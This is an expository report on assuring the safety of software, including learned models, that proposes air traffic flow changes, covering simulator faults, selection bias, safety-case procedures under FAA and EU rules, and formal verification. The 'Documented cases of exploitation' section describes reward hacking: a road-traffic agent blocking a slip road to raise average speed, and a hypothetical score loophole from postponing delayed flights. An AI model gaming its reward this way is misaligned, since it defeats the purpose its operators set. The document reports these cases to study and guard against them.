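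Testing plans on fresh scenarios corrects only for random errors. If a simulator lets heavy aircraft climb too fast, it will do so in every scenario. A search that compares thousands of plans will tend to favour those that depend on fast climbs, because the fault raises their scores.

A model's simplifications can also give a flawed plan a high score. Hoang and colleagues' model assumes that a flight held for 20 minutes enters every later sector exactly 20 minutes late, but the crew may fly faster and recover some of the time. A plan that fits delayed flights into a short gap in a busy sector would score well in the model, yet the flights could arrive too early and miss the gap. Hoang and colleagues do not report that their plans relied on such gaps, but their scoring would not penalise a plan that did.

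Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the resulting error can be. They created artificial data on refugees and the cities that receive them, designed so that no assignment method could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. A common evaluation method, in which a model predicts the benefit of assignments chosen using its own predictions, nevertheless produced estimated gains of about 60%. They also prove that using separate data to choose and evaluate assignments does not always help, since both models can be biased. The study is not about aviation, but flow planners also optimise over a model's predictions and then use the same model to estimate the gain.

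A saving that depends on a simulator error will often disappear after a small change in wind or climb rate, or in a different simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a simple hand-written program can reproduce behaviour that looks impossible. If it can, the fault is probably in the simulator. Engineers can correct it and run the search again, though the new search may find another fault.

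A second simulator can reveal an error in the first only if it doesn't share that error. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues note that iFACTS and iTEC, prediction tools that British controllers use, rely on BADA, Eurocontrol's model of aircraft performance. The team's research simulator uses a simplified version of BADA, so an error in BADA could affect all three.

### Documented cases of exploitation

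A limited search of published research found no well-documented case of a learned air traffic agent exploiting a loophole in its reward or a fault in its simulator. The program that issued 113 instructions is similar, but its researchers had left out the penalty to see the effect. *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) gives only a general warning that extra rewards meant to speed up training can cause unintended behaviour.

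*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the closest case, a road traffic simulation in which a program controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the program earned its reward for a high average speed. It learned to stop a car permanently on the slip road, so traffic on the motorway stayed fast while the cars behind the stopped one never got through.

A flow management score could have a similar loophole. If it averaged delay only over flights that landed before the simulated day ended, software could improve the score by postponing a badly delayed flight past midnight. Counting every planned flight would close the loophole.

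*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from several branches of machine learning. Some programs satisfied a badly specified reward, and others broke limits that their designers thought the environment enforced. The accounts show that the problem is not confined to one method. The collection includes only surprising cases, so it can't show how often the problem occurs.

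### Models trained on past practice

A model trained on traffic records is most reliable for decisions that managers have made often, but a non-obvious proposal may be one they have never tried. Suppose managers have sent extra flights through South only in clear weather. The records would show that South handled the extra flights easily, and a model trained on them could predict the same for a stormy afternoon. Tests on past days would not reveal the mistake because none of those days combined storms with extra traffic in South.

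Bastani and colleagues construct a mathematical example in which a model's error is small and stable on historical data but becomes large when a new policy changes the mix of cases. A model's high accuracy on past traffic is therefore weak evidence about a proposal that departs from past practice.

A high score may be wrong when the records contain few or no similar cases, so a proposing system could show the number of such cases beside each proposal. Some methods restrict the search to plans close to past practice. This makes predictions more reliable but excludes many of the non-obvious proposals the software was meant to find.

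Analysts can also evaluate a new policy using only past cases in which people did what it recommends. This method doesn't need a model of what would otherwise have happened, but the past decisions must have been partly random, with known probabilities. Traffic managers don't reroute flights at random, so a limited trial usually provides better evidence.

### Airlines that respond to the change

Both ASPaeroFlow and Regulation Zero 2 take the airlines' planned flights as given. But airlines choose routes partly to avoid delay, so a proposal that changes the delays may also change the routes. Suppose a proposal reduces traffic in North to capacity and removes the delay there. Four flights that had planned a longer route around North now have a reason to return, and if they do, North will be four flights over capacity. The forecast, though correct for the original flight plans, would miss this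 overload.

Airlines have more time to respond to a permanent change. A route that saves five minutes may attract flights from neighbouring routes and, by the next season, additional services. Airlines can also avoid a regulation by filing a slightly different route around the area it covers, which moves traffic into a sector the regulation was not meant to affect.

When airlines reroute flights to where a change has reduced delay, forecasts tend to underestimate traffic there, whereas random errors would fall on both sides. Designers can include route choice in the simulation and rerun it until routes and delays stabilize. They can also ask airlines beforehand how they would respond, but introducing the change gradually gives better evidence because it shows what airlines actually do.

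### Forecast errors and full sectors

Traffic and weather also change regardless of the proposal. A search that runs for two and a half hours finishes with data at least that old. Hoang and Delahaye report that flow managers in Europe made short-notice updates to regulations twice as often in 2023 as in 2022.

Optimised plans are especially sensitive to such changes because they often use all available capacity. In the three-sector example, the best plan rerouted eight flights into South, filling it to its limit of 38, because each reroute spares a flight from waiting on the ground. It also left North and East exactly at capacity.

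Suppose the error in the forecast for South is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 flights. With 38 flights planned, South is about as likely as not to exceed its capacity. If North and East had similar, independent errors, the chance that all three sectors stayed within capacity would be only one in eight. With three reroutes, South has 33 planned flights and a margin of five, so an overload requires an error of more than 1.67 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5%.

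Designers can create such a margin in three ways. A *fixed margin* keeps the same number of places free every day. *Chance-constrained optimisation* limits the probability of breaking a constraint, here to 5%. *Robust optimisation* requires the plan to meet the constraint for every error within a stated range, here up to six flights.

To compare the plans' delays, we assume that a flight waits 30 minutes on the ground to avoid North's busy hour, or 90 minutes to avoid East's busy period as well. Every plan still removes 12 flights from North and 6 from East. The table leaves out extra flying time and applies the margin only to South.

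| Method | Flights planned in South | Reroutes | Chance of overload in South | Total ground delay (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No margin | 38 | 8 | 50% | 120 |
| Fixed margin of 4 flights | 34 | 4 | 9% | 360 |
| Chance constraint of 5% | 33 | 3 | 5% | 450 |
| Robust to errors of up to 6 flights | 32 | 2 | 2% | 540 |

The delay rises steeply with fewer than six reroutes, because some flights due to cross East then need the 90-minute wait. If managers refused such long waits, East would stay over capacity, and the margin in South would have moved the risk to East.

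A fixed margin is easy to explain and check, but it doesn't adjust for differences between days. If the standard deviation fell to 1 flight, the chance constraint would allow six reroutes and reduce the ground delay to 180 minutes, while the delay under the fixed margin would stay at 360 minutes. If the standard deviation rose to 5, the chance of overload with the fixed margin would rise to 21%. The chance constraint would then allow no reroutes, because the risk of overload would be slightly above 5% even with South's original 30 flights.

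A chance constraint needs a reliable estimate of how often large errors occur, which is hard to get for rare storms. It also limits the risk in each sector separately, so if 100 sectors each had a 5% risk, about five would be overloaded in a typical hour. Robust optimisation needs only a range of errors, but it gives no protection outside that range and can be very cautious within it. To protect against errors of up to nine flights, South would have to give up one of its original 30 flights.

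In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that average performance is a poor guide when rare events cause most of the harm, and they cite chance constraints and worst-case objectives as established ways to handle this problem. Several of the slot allocation models that Hoang and colleagues review use chance constraints, some to allow for uncertain capacity, but Regulation Zero 2 does not. Hoang and colleagues expect its regulations to need only small adjustments as conditions change, because the slot system preserves the order of flights, but have not yet tested this.

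Planners can detect the problem by rescoring a finished plan with later forecasts, or by recording how often sectors that were full in the plan became overloaded on the day.

### How far human plans share these faults

Supporters of systems that propose changes can reply that human planners also stop at an acceptable plan, overlook problems their plans cause for others, rely on past experience and work from uncertain forecasts. In an example from Hoang and Delahaye, flow managers in Munich, Vienna and Zurich each restrict traffic during the same storms, and their measures conflict. It would therefore be unfair to reject a proposal for being imperfect without comparing it with the plan that people would otherwise have made.

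There is little evidence on how machine-proposed flow management plans compare with the decisions of experienced managers. Hoang and colleagues had limited access to past records, so they could not compare their plans with the regulations that the authorities had issued. The capping method in their tests is a poor stand-in for experienced managers, because Eurocontrol warns against such blanket caps in its guidance.

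The evidence so far suggests that people are better than machines at separating aircraft. Trainees on the NATS course are expected to earn mostly full marks in each exercise. Falcon failed three of the four areas in January 2025. Hawk, a rules-based program, failed all four at that time but, after revisions, passed everything except safety in August. Both were prototypes, so the results don't show what a mature system could do.

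The reply is weakest for the selection effect and for simulator errors. With the same errors as in the earlier example, a planner who compared ten options would overestimate the best one by a little under 3 minutes, while software that tested 1,000 would overestimate it by nearly 6. Planners also can't try thousands of variations, so they are less likely to find one that benefits from a fault in the forecasting tool. If all 22 regional centres in the United States used the same proposing system, a fault in it could affect all of them at once, whereas 22 teams of managers are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

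## Setting the safety requirement before testing

A test can show that a proposal is safe enough only if someone has decided beforehand what "safe enough" means. A team that chooses its criterion after seeing the results can pick one that the proposal meets, even without intending to.

In the United States, the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) gives the procedure for setting the requirement. It is written for the Air Traffic Organization, the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control. Air traffic providers in the European Union follow *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017). Both documents require providers to look for hazards and reduce the risk before a change takes effect, but they differ in who checks the analysis and how they define acceptable risk.

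Suppose the centre responsible for the West and East sectors in the first example wants to use software every day to propose reroutes from West through East. The change to assess is the introduction of the software, including every reroute it might propose.

### Describing the change and fixing the baseline

The FAA process has five phases: describe the system, identify hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. The description has to cover the purpose of the change, the people involved, the equipment, the procedures and the operating environment. For the reroute software, this includes the forecast it uses, the managers who review its proposals, the controllers in East and the weather in which the centre will use it.

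The scope of the analysis can easily be too narrow. The software is meant to solve a problem in West, but East receives the extra traffic, and later so do the sectors after East. The FAA advises staff to include an element when they are in doubt. It also tells them to consider whether a safeguard that works now will still work when other systems arrive. The European regulation adds the transition into service and any planned degraded modes, such as working without the software after a data failure.

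The baseline is a record of how the present system performs. It might include how often East exceeds its declared capacity, by how many aircraft, and with how many controllers on duty. The centre should collect these figures before it introduces the software, over a period that includes the conditions in which the software will be used. The software would look dangerous in July if compared with a quiet February, and safer than it is if compared with an unusually stormy summer.

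The description also determines how much analysis is needed. Under the FAA manual, a routine local change that follows established practice may need only a written description and a reason for finding no hazard. As a middle option, a small group of experts and staff representatives can look for hazards. If any of them sees a possible new hazard, the centre must convene a full safety panel.

Neither option would suit the reroute software. New air traffic control systems, new functions in decision support tools and changes to sectors normally need a full panel. Trials and prototypes that run live in the airspace normally need one too if no existing order covers them, so a provider can't avoid the analysis by calling the first months of use a test.

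### Identifying hazards

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In the example, one hazard is that East receives more aircraft than its controllers can handle. An outdated forecast could cause this, and it could lead to two aircraft passing too close together. Separating the hazard from its causes and effects helps the panel find other causes of the same hazard, such as two managers accepting separate reroutes without knowing about each other's decision.

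The panel also has to state the conditions in which each hazard matters. The FAA calls these conditions the system state. One extra aircraft may be harmless in clear weather but not when half the pilots in East are asking to avoid storms.

Software doesn't wear out like a mechanical part, but the National Academies describe two ways it can be unsafe while working exactly as programmed. Someone may use it outside the context it was designed for, or its specification may be wrong or incomplete. A search that treats capacity as a soft constraint is an example of the second if its users believe it never overloads a sector. The panel therefore has to consider what could go wrong when the software works as programmed, as well as when it breaks down.

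### Rating severity and likelihood

Severity and likelihood are separate ratings, and the panel settles severity first. The FAA uses five categories:

| Severity | General meaning | Typical example in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No immediate safety consequence | A traffic conflict with no threat of collision |
| Minor | Someone has to act, with ample time | Aircraft closer than normal but more than 500 feet apart |
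| Major | An accident is possible without a timely response | Aircraft between 100 and 500 feet apart |
| Hazardous | An accident is imminent or narrowly avoided | Aircraft less than 100 feet apart |
| Catastrophic | An accident kills at least one person | A fatal mid-air collision |

The panel rates every *credible* effect, meaning one it could reasonably expect within about 30 years, the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system. A less serious effect can carry a higher risk than the worst one if it happens far more often.

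When rating effects, the panel may consider safeguards only if they are already in operation and have proved effective. This excludes any protection that is part of the proposed change. If the reroute software has a new function that checks East's traffic, the panel first has to rate the risk as if that function did not exist.

Likelihood is the expected number of harmful events divided by the number of operations exposed to the hazard. The FAA divides likelihood into five categories, from *frequent* to *extremely improbable*, with boundaries at one event in 1,000 operations, one in 100,000, one in 10 million and one in a billion.

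The choice of denominator can change the result. Suppose the software makes 200 proposals a day and, as in the earlier example, one in 1,000 is both harmful and accepted. That is 73 harmful changes a year. If one in 1,000 of these leads to an event of major severity, the centre can expect 0.073 such events a year, or one in about 14 years. If each proposal exposes ten aircraft, there are 730,000 exposures a year and the rate is one in 10 million, which the FAA classes as *remote*. Dividing the same 0.073 events by all 7.3 million flights that cross the wider region would give one in 100 million, which is *extremely remote*. The second figure is wrong because most of those flights are never exposed to the hazard.

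The manual also has a table based on calendar time, in which one event in 14 years counts as extremely remote. The table applies only to hazards that affect all operations of a given type nationwide, so a single centre could not use it.

These calculations depend on the two assumed values of one in 1,000. Where no data exist, the FAA prefers modelling or figures from a similar change, and accepts expert judgment only after these. A history without accidents is not sufficient evidence, because the conditions that would cause one may not yet have occurred at the facility.

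A matrix then combines severity and likelihood into low, medium or high risk. The FAA does not allow a high-risk change to go ahead. A catastrophic effect that is extremely improbable normally counts as medium risk, but counts as high if a single failure could cause it or one fault could disable several safeguards at once. The manual's example is a pair of backup computers that run the same software and therefore contain the same errors.

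If a proposing system's search and its separate safety check use the same traffic forecast, a wrong forecast can produce a bad reroute and also cause the check to pass it. The panel would then have to treat the search and the check as one safeguard against forecast errors.

### Choosing safeguards and accepting the remaining risk

The FAA ranks safeguards in four groups. The best is to remove the hazard by design, followed by automatic safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. In the West and East example, the centre could:

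1. make East's capacity a hard constraint in the search;
2. have a separate program block any reroute that would overload East;
3. show the reviewing manager a warning with East's expected traffic;
4. require the manager to call East before accepting.

Human review of each proposal belongs to the last group, procedures and training, unless the design gives the reviewer additional support. The FAA considers training alone normally insufficient, and managers must explicitly agree before a provider relies only on procedures and training to protect against hazardous or catastrophic effects.

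The panel next estimates the risk that will remain once all safeguards are in place and turns the estimate into measurable targets. The FAA advises against using the worst effect as the measure. Collisions, for example, are too rare to count, but the centre could instead count the quarter-hours in which an accepted reroute put East over capacity. The panel also decides how long to monitor. A few weeks might be enough to show whether staff have learned a new procedure, but a new separation minimum could need several years.

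A named manager from the organisation affected then accepts the remaining risk in writing, along with the safeguards, targets and monitoring plan. This signature is separate from approval of the safety document, which only confirms that the analysis is sound. The software supplier can't sign, because nobody outside the Air Traffic Organization may accept risk on its behalf.

How senior the signatory must be depends on the scope of the change. Generally, a change is local if it affects no more than three facilities in one FAA service area. It is national if it affects facilities across the country, has high public visibility, or results from a decision by senior executives or Congress. If the initial risk was high, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, a separate office within the FAA, must also approve the safeguards.

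If monitoring after the change takes effect shows more risk than the panel predicted, the procedure allows the manager who accepted the original risk to recall the panel or accept the higher level as the new prediction. Both options require a revised document and new signatures, and high risk remains unacceptable, but the second lets an organisation relax its requirement after seeing the results. A provider can guard against this by deciding in advance what result would lead it to withdraw the change.

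### How the European procedure differs

The European regulation applies to changes to a *functional system*, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that together provide a service. According to EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019), a provider must notify its authority of each planned change and inform other providers and, where feasible, affected airlines. The authority then decides whether to review the safety argument, based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. If it does, the provider must wait for approval.

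| | FAA Air Traffic Organization | Regulation 2017/373 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | A separate FAA office approves specified changes, such as those to separation standards | The authority learns of every change to a functional system and selects which to review |
| Severity and likelihood | Standard categories | Each provider develops its own scheme |
| Condition for going ahead | No high risk remains | The change meets safety criteria justified for it, normally including being as safe as before |
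| After introduction | Staff compare results with the predicted risk | Staff monitor whether the change continues to meet its criteria |

The European criteria must be specific and verifiable. They may use a numerical level of risk or a related measure, such as the frequency of overloads. A provider may accept a temporary reduction in safety if a later improvement will offset it, or a permanent reduction if the provider can show that the reduction has other benefits. In either case, the total risk must remain acceptable.

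An FAA panel could therefore approve a change that raises a hazard from low risk to medium, whereas a European provider would have to justify any reduction in safety. However, the FAA's common categories make it harder for a provider to choose a lenient scale.

The duties also depend on who runs the software. An air traffic control provider has to show that the operation will be acceptably safe. Other providers, including flow management providers, have to show that their service behaves only as specified in a stated context. If a flow management body introduced the reroute software, its own argument could be complete without settling whether East's controllers can handle the result. The control centre would have to assess that, and the two would have to agree on their assumptions. According to *CRD to NPA 2014-13*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) record of its consultation,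 the most contentious issues included changes involving several organisations, the choice of safety criteria and the authority's freedom to decide what to review.

### Absolute and relative criteria

An absolute criterion sets a fixed limit, such as a target level of safety. A relative criterion compares the changed system with the present one, usually requiring it to be no less safe.

The best-known absolute figure is the target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours, in ICAO's guidance on en-route airspace design and separation minima. It covers only collisions between aircraft, not accidents with other causes such as engine failure or a bad landing. The target applies separately to the loss of lateral, longitudinal and vertical separation, so a design that just met it in all three dimensions would have a total of 15 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour.

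Planners use a collision risk model to check whether a proposed change meets the target. To assess closer parallel routes, for example, they estimate how often aircraft stray from their route and by how far, how often other aircraft pass nearby, and how likely a collision would then be. The model calculates a collision rate from these estimates, and that rate has to be below the target.

The figure does not apply directly to the reroute software, which leaves the separation minimum unchanged. The software's main danger is that an overloaded controller will fail to maintain that minimum. Calculating a collision rate would require a reliable estimate of how one extra aircraft affects the chance of a missed conflict. Without that estimate, the rate would look precise but depend mainly on a guess.

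An absolute limit can also permit a large increase in risk or reject an improvement. A change that raised the collision risk from 1 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁹ would still meet the target, while one that reduced it from 8 × 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ would fail.

A relative criterion gives a more sensible answer in both cases but can mislead in other ways. If the existing system is poor, a change is easy to approve because it is judged only against that system. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of ten changes increases risk by 5%, too little for the provider to detect, and each is compared with the latest system, the final risk is about 63% higher than at the start. Comparing each change with the original system would reveal the trend.

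The unit used for the safety requirement also matters. If traffic grows by half and the accident rate per flight hour stays the same, the expected number of accidents also grows by half. An average for the whole centre can hide a transfer of risk, since software could reduce overloads in West and increase them by the same number in East.

For this software, the centre could require that overloads become no more frequent in any sector, that no accepted reroute is forecast to take a sector above its declared capacity, and that the remaining risk is below the provider's absolute limit. The centre can measure the first two within months. They protect against accidents only if declared capacity reflects what controllers can handle, so the safety argument also needs evidence that it does.

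### Why flying alone cannot demonstrate the target

It may seem simpler to introduce a change carefully and count accidents. The arithmetic rules this out for a target as low as ICAO's.

Assume that accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per flight hour. The probability of no accident in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

1. e^(−λn) = 0.05
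2. λn = ln 20, which is about 3.0
3. λ = 3/n, approximately

To bring the bound down to 5 × 10⁻⁹, n has to be 3 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁹), or 6 × 10⁸ flight hours without an accident. The United States has about 45,000 flights a day. At two hours each, close to the average in the FAA manual, they total about 33 million flight hours a year. The demonstration would take 18 years if every flight in the country used the changed system, or about 400 years if only one of the 22 regional centres used it and traffic were evenly divided among them.

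Passing would also require a system much better than the target. A system with a true rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ would have only a 5% chance of completing the 18 years without an accident. Even at one fifth of that rate, the chance would be only 55%. A single accident would not prove that the system had missed the target, but it would extend the required time to about 29 years.

The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes. Over 18 years, a provider would replace the software many times, and traffic, aircraft and procedures would change too. Results from an old version count towards a new one only if there is some other reason to believe the two are equally safe.

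Two papers from 1993 make the general argument about software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini show that a good record is weak evidence by itself. If an observer knows only that a system has run for a given time without failure, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failure is only about one half. They also consider other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and conclude that it can't justify confidence in extremely low failure rates either.

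In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli examine a possible way around the problem, which is to write several versions of a program and argue that they are unlikely to fail together. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would very rarely fail at the same time. But separately written versions can share mistakes, and proving that they almost never fail together would again require an impractical amount of testing.

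Live evidence can be hard to obtain even for less demanding claims. The National Academies describe an operator that asked the FAA in 2021 to allow commercial cargo flights in an experimental, automated aircraft with a safety pilot on board. The operator argued that collecting enough data on separate test flights would be too expensive, and that those flights might not represent normal operations. The FAA refused the request in 2022.

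More frequent events are much easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one proposal in 1,000 would overload a neighbouring sector, a centre needs about 3,000 representative proposals with no overloads. At 200 proposals a day, this takes 15 days. The test does not cover conditions that did not occur in those 15 days, such as winter storms, and a rate of one in 1,000 can be too high if reviewers miss the bad cases. The centre therefore has to combine direct tests of common events with calculation, proof and simulation for rare ones.

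### What rules on AI add

Rules written for AI mostly add requirements about data, training, documentation and human oversight. They do not replace the assessment of the operational change.

EASA published its proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. It covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and check that the model performs adequately throughout them. For reroute software trained on past traffic, these requirements would expose the lack of storm cases described earlier. The proposal is not binding, and EASA has to issue a decision before the text takes effect. EASA also planned a second proposal to adapt the framework to particular fields of aviation.

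ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation. It is intended to give developers a process for building and approving safety-related aviation products that contain machine learning. The standard was still in draft in 2025, and its first version focuses on models that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. Developers can use a standard to gain approval only if a regulator accepts it for that purpose.

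The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in use. A provider can test the version of a learned model that will operate, but a learning model may change between testing and the time a manager receives its proposal. The roadmap recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk applications. It is a plan for developing methods and creates no approval requirement of its own.

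The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 but leaves most of aviation to aviation law. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI used as a safety component, including rules on air traffic management, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic.

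The Act also might not cover every system that proposes changes. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some conventional optimisation software from the definition of AI, so an integer program and a trained model could suggest the same reroute but fall under different rules. The hazard to East would be the same, which is a good reason to base the safety requirement on the effect of the change rather than the technique that produced it.

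Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget has applied to US federal agencies, including the FAA, since April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They had a year to document these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply unless an official grants a waiver. Limited pilot programmes can be exempt under certain conditions.

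Whether an advisory tool is high-impact depends on how much its output determines what managers do. The memorandum sets no numerical safety level, so an agency could complete every required practice and still not know how many overloads are acceptable. That figure has to come from the safety criteria. An exemption for a pilot programme does not remove the FAA's own requirement to analyse a live trial.

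### Approving a bounded set of outputs

A full panel can't assess each of 200 proposals a day, but it can assess a defined set of permitted proposals once. Managers may then use any proposal in the set without a new safety analysis. The FAA already treats some routine changes similarly. If a change follows a process that has passed a safety assessment and raises no new concern, staff only need to document it. Romania's aviation authority, AACR, also separates routine changes from those that require examination.

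For the West and East software, the permitted set might have these limits:

- the flight has not yet departed;
- the new route is one of four that the centre has already assessed;
- the forecast is no more than five minutes old;
- East has its normal staff and no storms;
- East and every later sector stay within declared capacity after the reroute;
- the proposal expires if no manager accepts it within ten minutes.

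The panel analyses the worst proposals that these limits allow, even if the software is unlikely to make them. It might consider three reroutes arriving in East together, just after the forecast has become wrong. If the result is unacceptable, the panel tightens a limit, for example by keeping one place in East free. The panel doesn't need to predict which proposals the search will choose, so this approach also works when nobody can follow how the search chooses them.

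The limits must apply to combinations of proposals as well as to single ones. If East is forecast to have nine aircraft and its limit is ten, two managers could each accept a reroute that adds one aircraft, and the two reroutes together would bring the forecast to eleven. The check must therefore run again when a manager accepts a reroute, and it must count all reroutes already accepted. A separate program should enforce the limits, because an error in the system that proposes the changes could otherwise also affect the check.

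Proposals outside the set may still be safe. A manager can send them for individual assessment, if there is time, or discard them. The set may exclude some of the most useful non-obvious proposals, because the panel could include only the kinds of change it knew how to analyse.

The same boundary helps when the supplier updates the software. If a new version can still produce only permitted proposals, the worst-case analysis remains valid. But the new version may come closer to the limits more often, or produce so many proposals that managers stop examining them. The centre has to check these effects separately, and a new or changed function may require a full panel. In unforeseen circumstances, the FAA allows urgent temporary fixes before analysis, but the responsible official has to report the fix within two days and ensure the analysis is done within 30.

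The centre would have to return to the first step before permitting reroutes in storms or for aircraft already in flight. It would need a new baseline for those conditions, a new list of hazards and another signature accepting the risk.

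## Checking proposals by rule and by proof

Once a provider has set its safety criteria, software can test a proposal against them before anyone spends time simulating it. A rule check examines one proposal in a fraction of a second, while a proof takes specialists much longer but can cover every case a procedure allows.

### An independent rule check

The cheapest safeguard is a small, separate program that recalculates the effects of each proposal and rejects any that break a fixed rule. For reroutes, it needs at least five rules:

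- *Capacity:* no sector on the new route receives more aircraft than its declared capacity.
- *Separation:* the new path keeps the separation minimum from all other predicted paths.
- *Closed airspace:* the flight does not cross a military or other closed area during the closure.
- *Fuel:* the aircraft carries enough for the new route plus its required reserve.
- *Route validity:* every part of the route exists, joins the next part, and is open in that direction and at that level.

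The separation rule works only for the near future. Hours before departure, nobody can predict positions well enough to know which aircraft will come within five miles of each other. At that stage the check has to rely on capacity and leave separation to the controllers.

The check should not share code or data with the proposing system. Suppose the system's route database lacks a military closure announced that morning. The system sends a flight through the closed area, and a check that reads the same database passes it. Likewise, if both programs use a counting function that omits any flight entering East at exactly 14:15, both will undercount.

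The checking program can rarely be completely independent of the proposing system, since both may need the same traffic forecast. Even separately written programs can share mistakes, so developers should write the check from the published rules, not from the proposing system's specification. They can then test it with deliberately faulty proposals, including at least one that breaks each rule, and confirm that it rejects them all.

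The check does not depend on how the search works. *NASA Langley's Formal Methods Research in Support of the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (Butler et al.) describes a similar arrangement for aircraft that resolve conflicts themselves. The researchers wrote explicit criteria for a safe manoeuvre and verified the mathematics by computer. Two aircraft can then use different algorithms and still stay apart, as long as both algorithms meet the criteria.

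### Bad proposals that pass the check

In the West and East example, the check rejects the proposal to move three flights because it would overload East. It accepts moving two and holding the third on the ground, which puts each sector at its limit of ten aircraft.

The accepted plan could still overload East. Suppose seven of East's ten aircraft enter between 14:08 and 14:15, and eight of the ten expected in the next quarter of an hour enter before 14:23. Each period passes the check with ten aircraft, but the controller receives fifteen in the 15 minutes from 14:08. Developers can fix this by checking 15-minute periods that start every minute.

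Other faults are harder to remove. The two rerouted flights might cross East's main stream of traffic at the same level. Dhodapkar, Smidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control in Autonomous Airspace* that workload depends on the number of aircraft, how close they are, how fast they converge and whether streams cross. Ten aircraft in single file are easier to handle than ten on crossing paths, but the capacity rule sets the same limit for both. A lower limit for crossing traffic would help, but the developers would need evidence from controllers to set it.

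### Model, property, and proof or counterexample

A rule check examines only the proposals it receives, so it cannot show that a standing procedure will work in all the traffic it might meet. *Formal verification* can show this for a model of the procedure. Analysts write the model, which lists the possible situations and the steps between them, and state a property that must always hold. They then use software to find either a proof that the property holds throughout the model or a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

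In the earlier case, two managers each consider one reroute when East already has nine expected aircraft. Each manager first reads the current count, then accepts the reroute if that count was below ten. The property to check is that East never has more than ten expected aircraft.

This model has only 12 reachable states, so a program can visit them all. One of the 12 breaks the property:

1. Manager A reads a count of nine.
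2. Manager B reads a count of nine.
3. A accepts, and the count rises to ten.
4. B accepts, and the count rises to eleven.

A test in which one manager finishes before the other starts would not reveal this fault. Making the software read the count and add the flight in a single step fixes it, because nobody can then act in between.

With this change, a short proof covers any number of managers and reroutes. The count starts at ten or below, and each step adds one aircraft only if the count is nine or below, so the count never exceeds ten.

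Checking every state suits models with a finite number of states, while this kind of step-by-step proof can also cover infinitely many. Both methods depend on the model including everything that matters. In this model, only accepted reroutes add aircraft to East. If an airline files a new flight through East, or a delay moves a flight into the period, the count can exceed ten even though the proof is correct.

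### NASA's proof of an airport procedure

NASA used formal verification on a complete operating concept, the Small Aircraft Transportation System, which was meant for small airports without a control tower or radar. Jones, Williams and colleagues explain in *IFR Operations at Non-Towered, Non-Radar Airports* that when pilots had to fly by instruments, such airports could handle only one arrival or departure at a time. The new concept would let several aircraft approach together, with the pilots responsible for keeping their aircraft apart.

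*Safety Verification of the Small Aircraft Transportation System Concept of Operations*, by Carreño and Muñoz, describes the rules for a reserved area around the airport, typically 12 nautical miles in radius and 3,000 feet high. An automated system on the ground admits aircraft to this area and assigns each one a leader to follow and a holding point in case it has to break off its landing. Aircraft wait at 3,000 or 2,000 feet on the left or right side, then join a single path to the runway.

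The analysts divided the area into zones and turned the rules into 24 permitted transitions, such as descending from 3,000 to 2,000 feet. Starting from an empty area, a search program found 54,280 reachable states and checked each one. The team also proved that the search program itself was correct. The results included the following:

- No holding position ever contains more than one aircraft.
- An aircraft that breaks off its landing always has a free place to wait.
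- Aircraft land in the assigned order.
- Every aircraft eventually lands or leaves.
- No group of aircraft can block one another permanently.

The last property rules out a deadlock. Suppose an aircraft at 2,000 feet has to follow one waiting above it at 3,000 feet. The lower aircraft can't start its approach until its leader does, and the leader can't descend because the lower aircraft is in the way, so both would wait forever. The search showed that the rules for assigning leaders never produce this arrangement.

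The zone model contains no speeds or distances. Muñoz, Dowek and Carreño present this as a strength in *Modeling and Verification of an Air Traffic Concept of Operations*, because the results depend on the logic of the rules and not on aircraft performance. But such a model cannot show whether two aircraft in neighbouring zones are a safe distance apart or almost touching.

In *Hybrid Verification of an Air Traffic Operational Concept*, Muñoz and Dowek built a hybrid model, which combines separate steps with continuous movement, to prove distances between aircraft. In one layout, the approach is 15 nautical miles long, aircraft fly at 90 to 120 knots, and each starts its approach once its leader is six miles ahead. Carreño and Muñoz report a guaranteed spacing of three miles on the approach and 4.66 miles after a missed landing.

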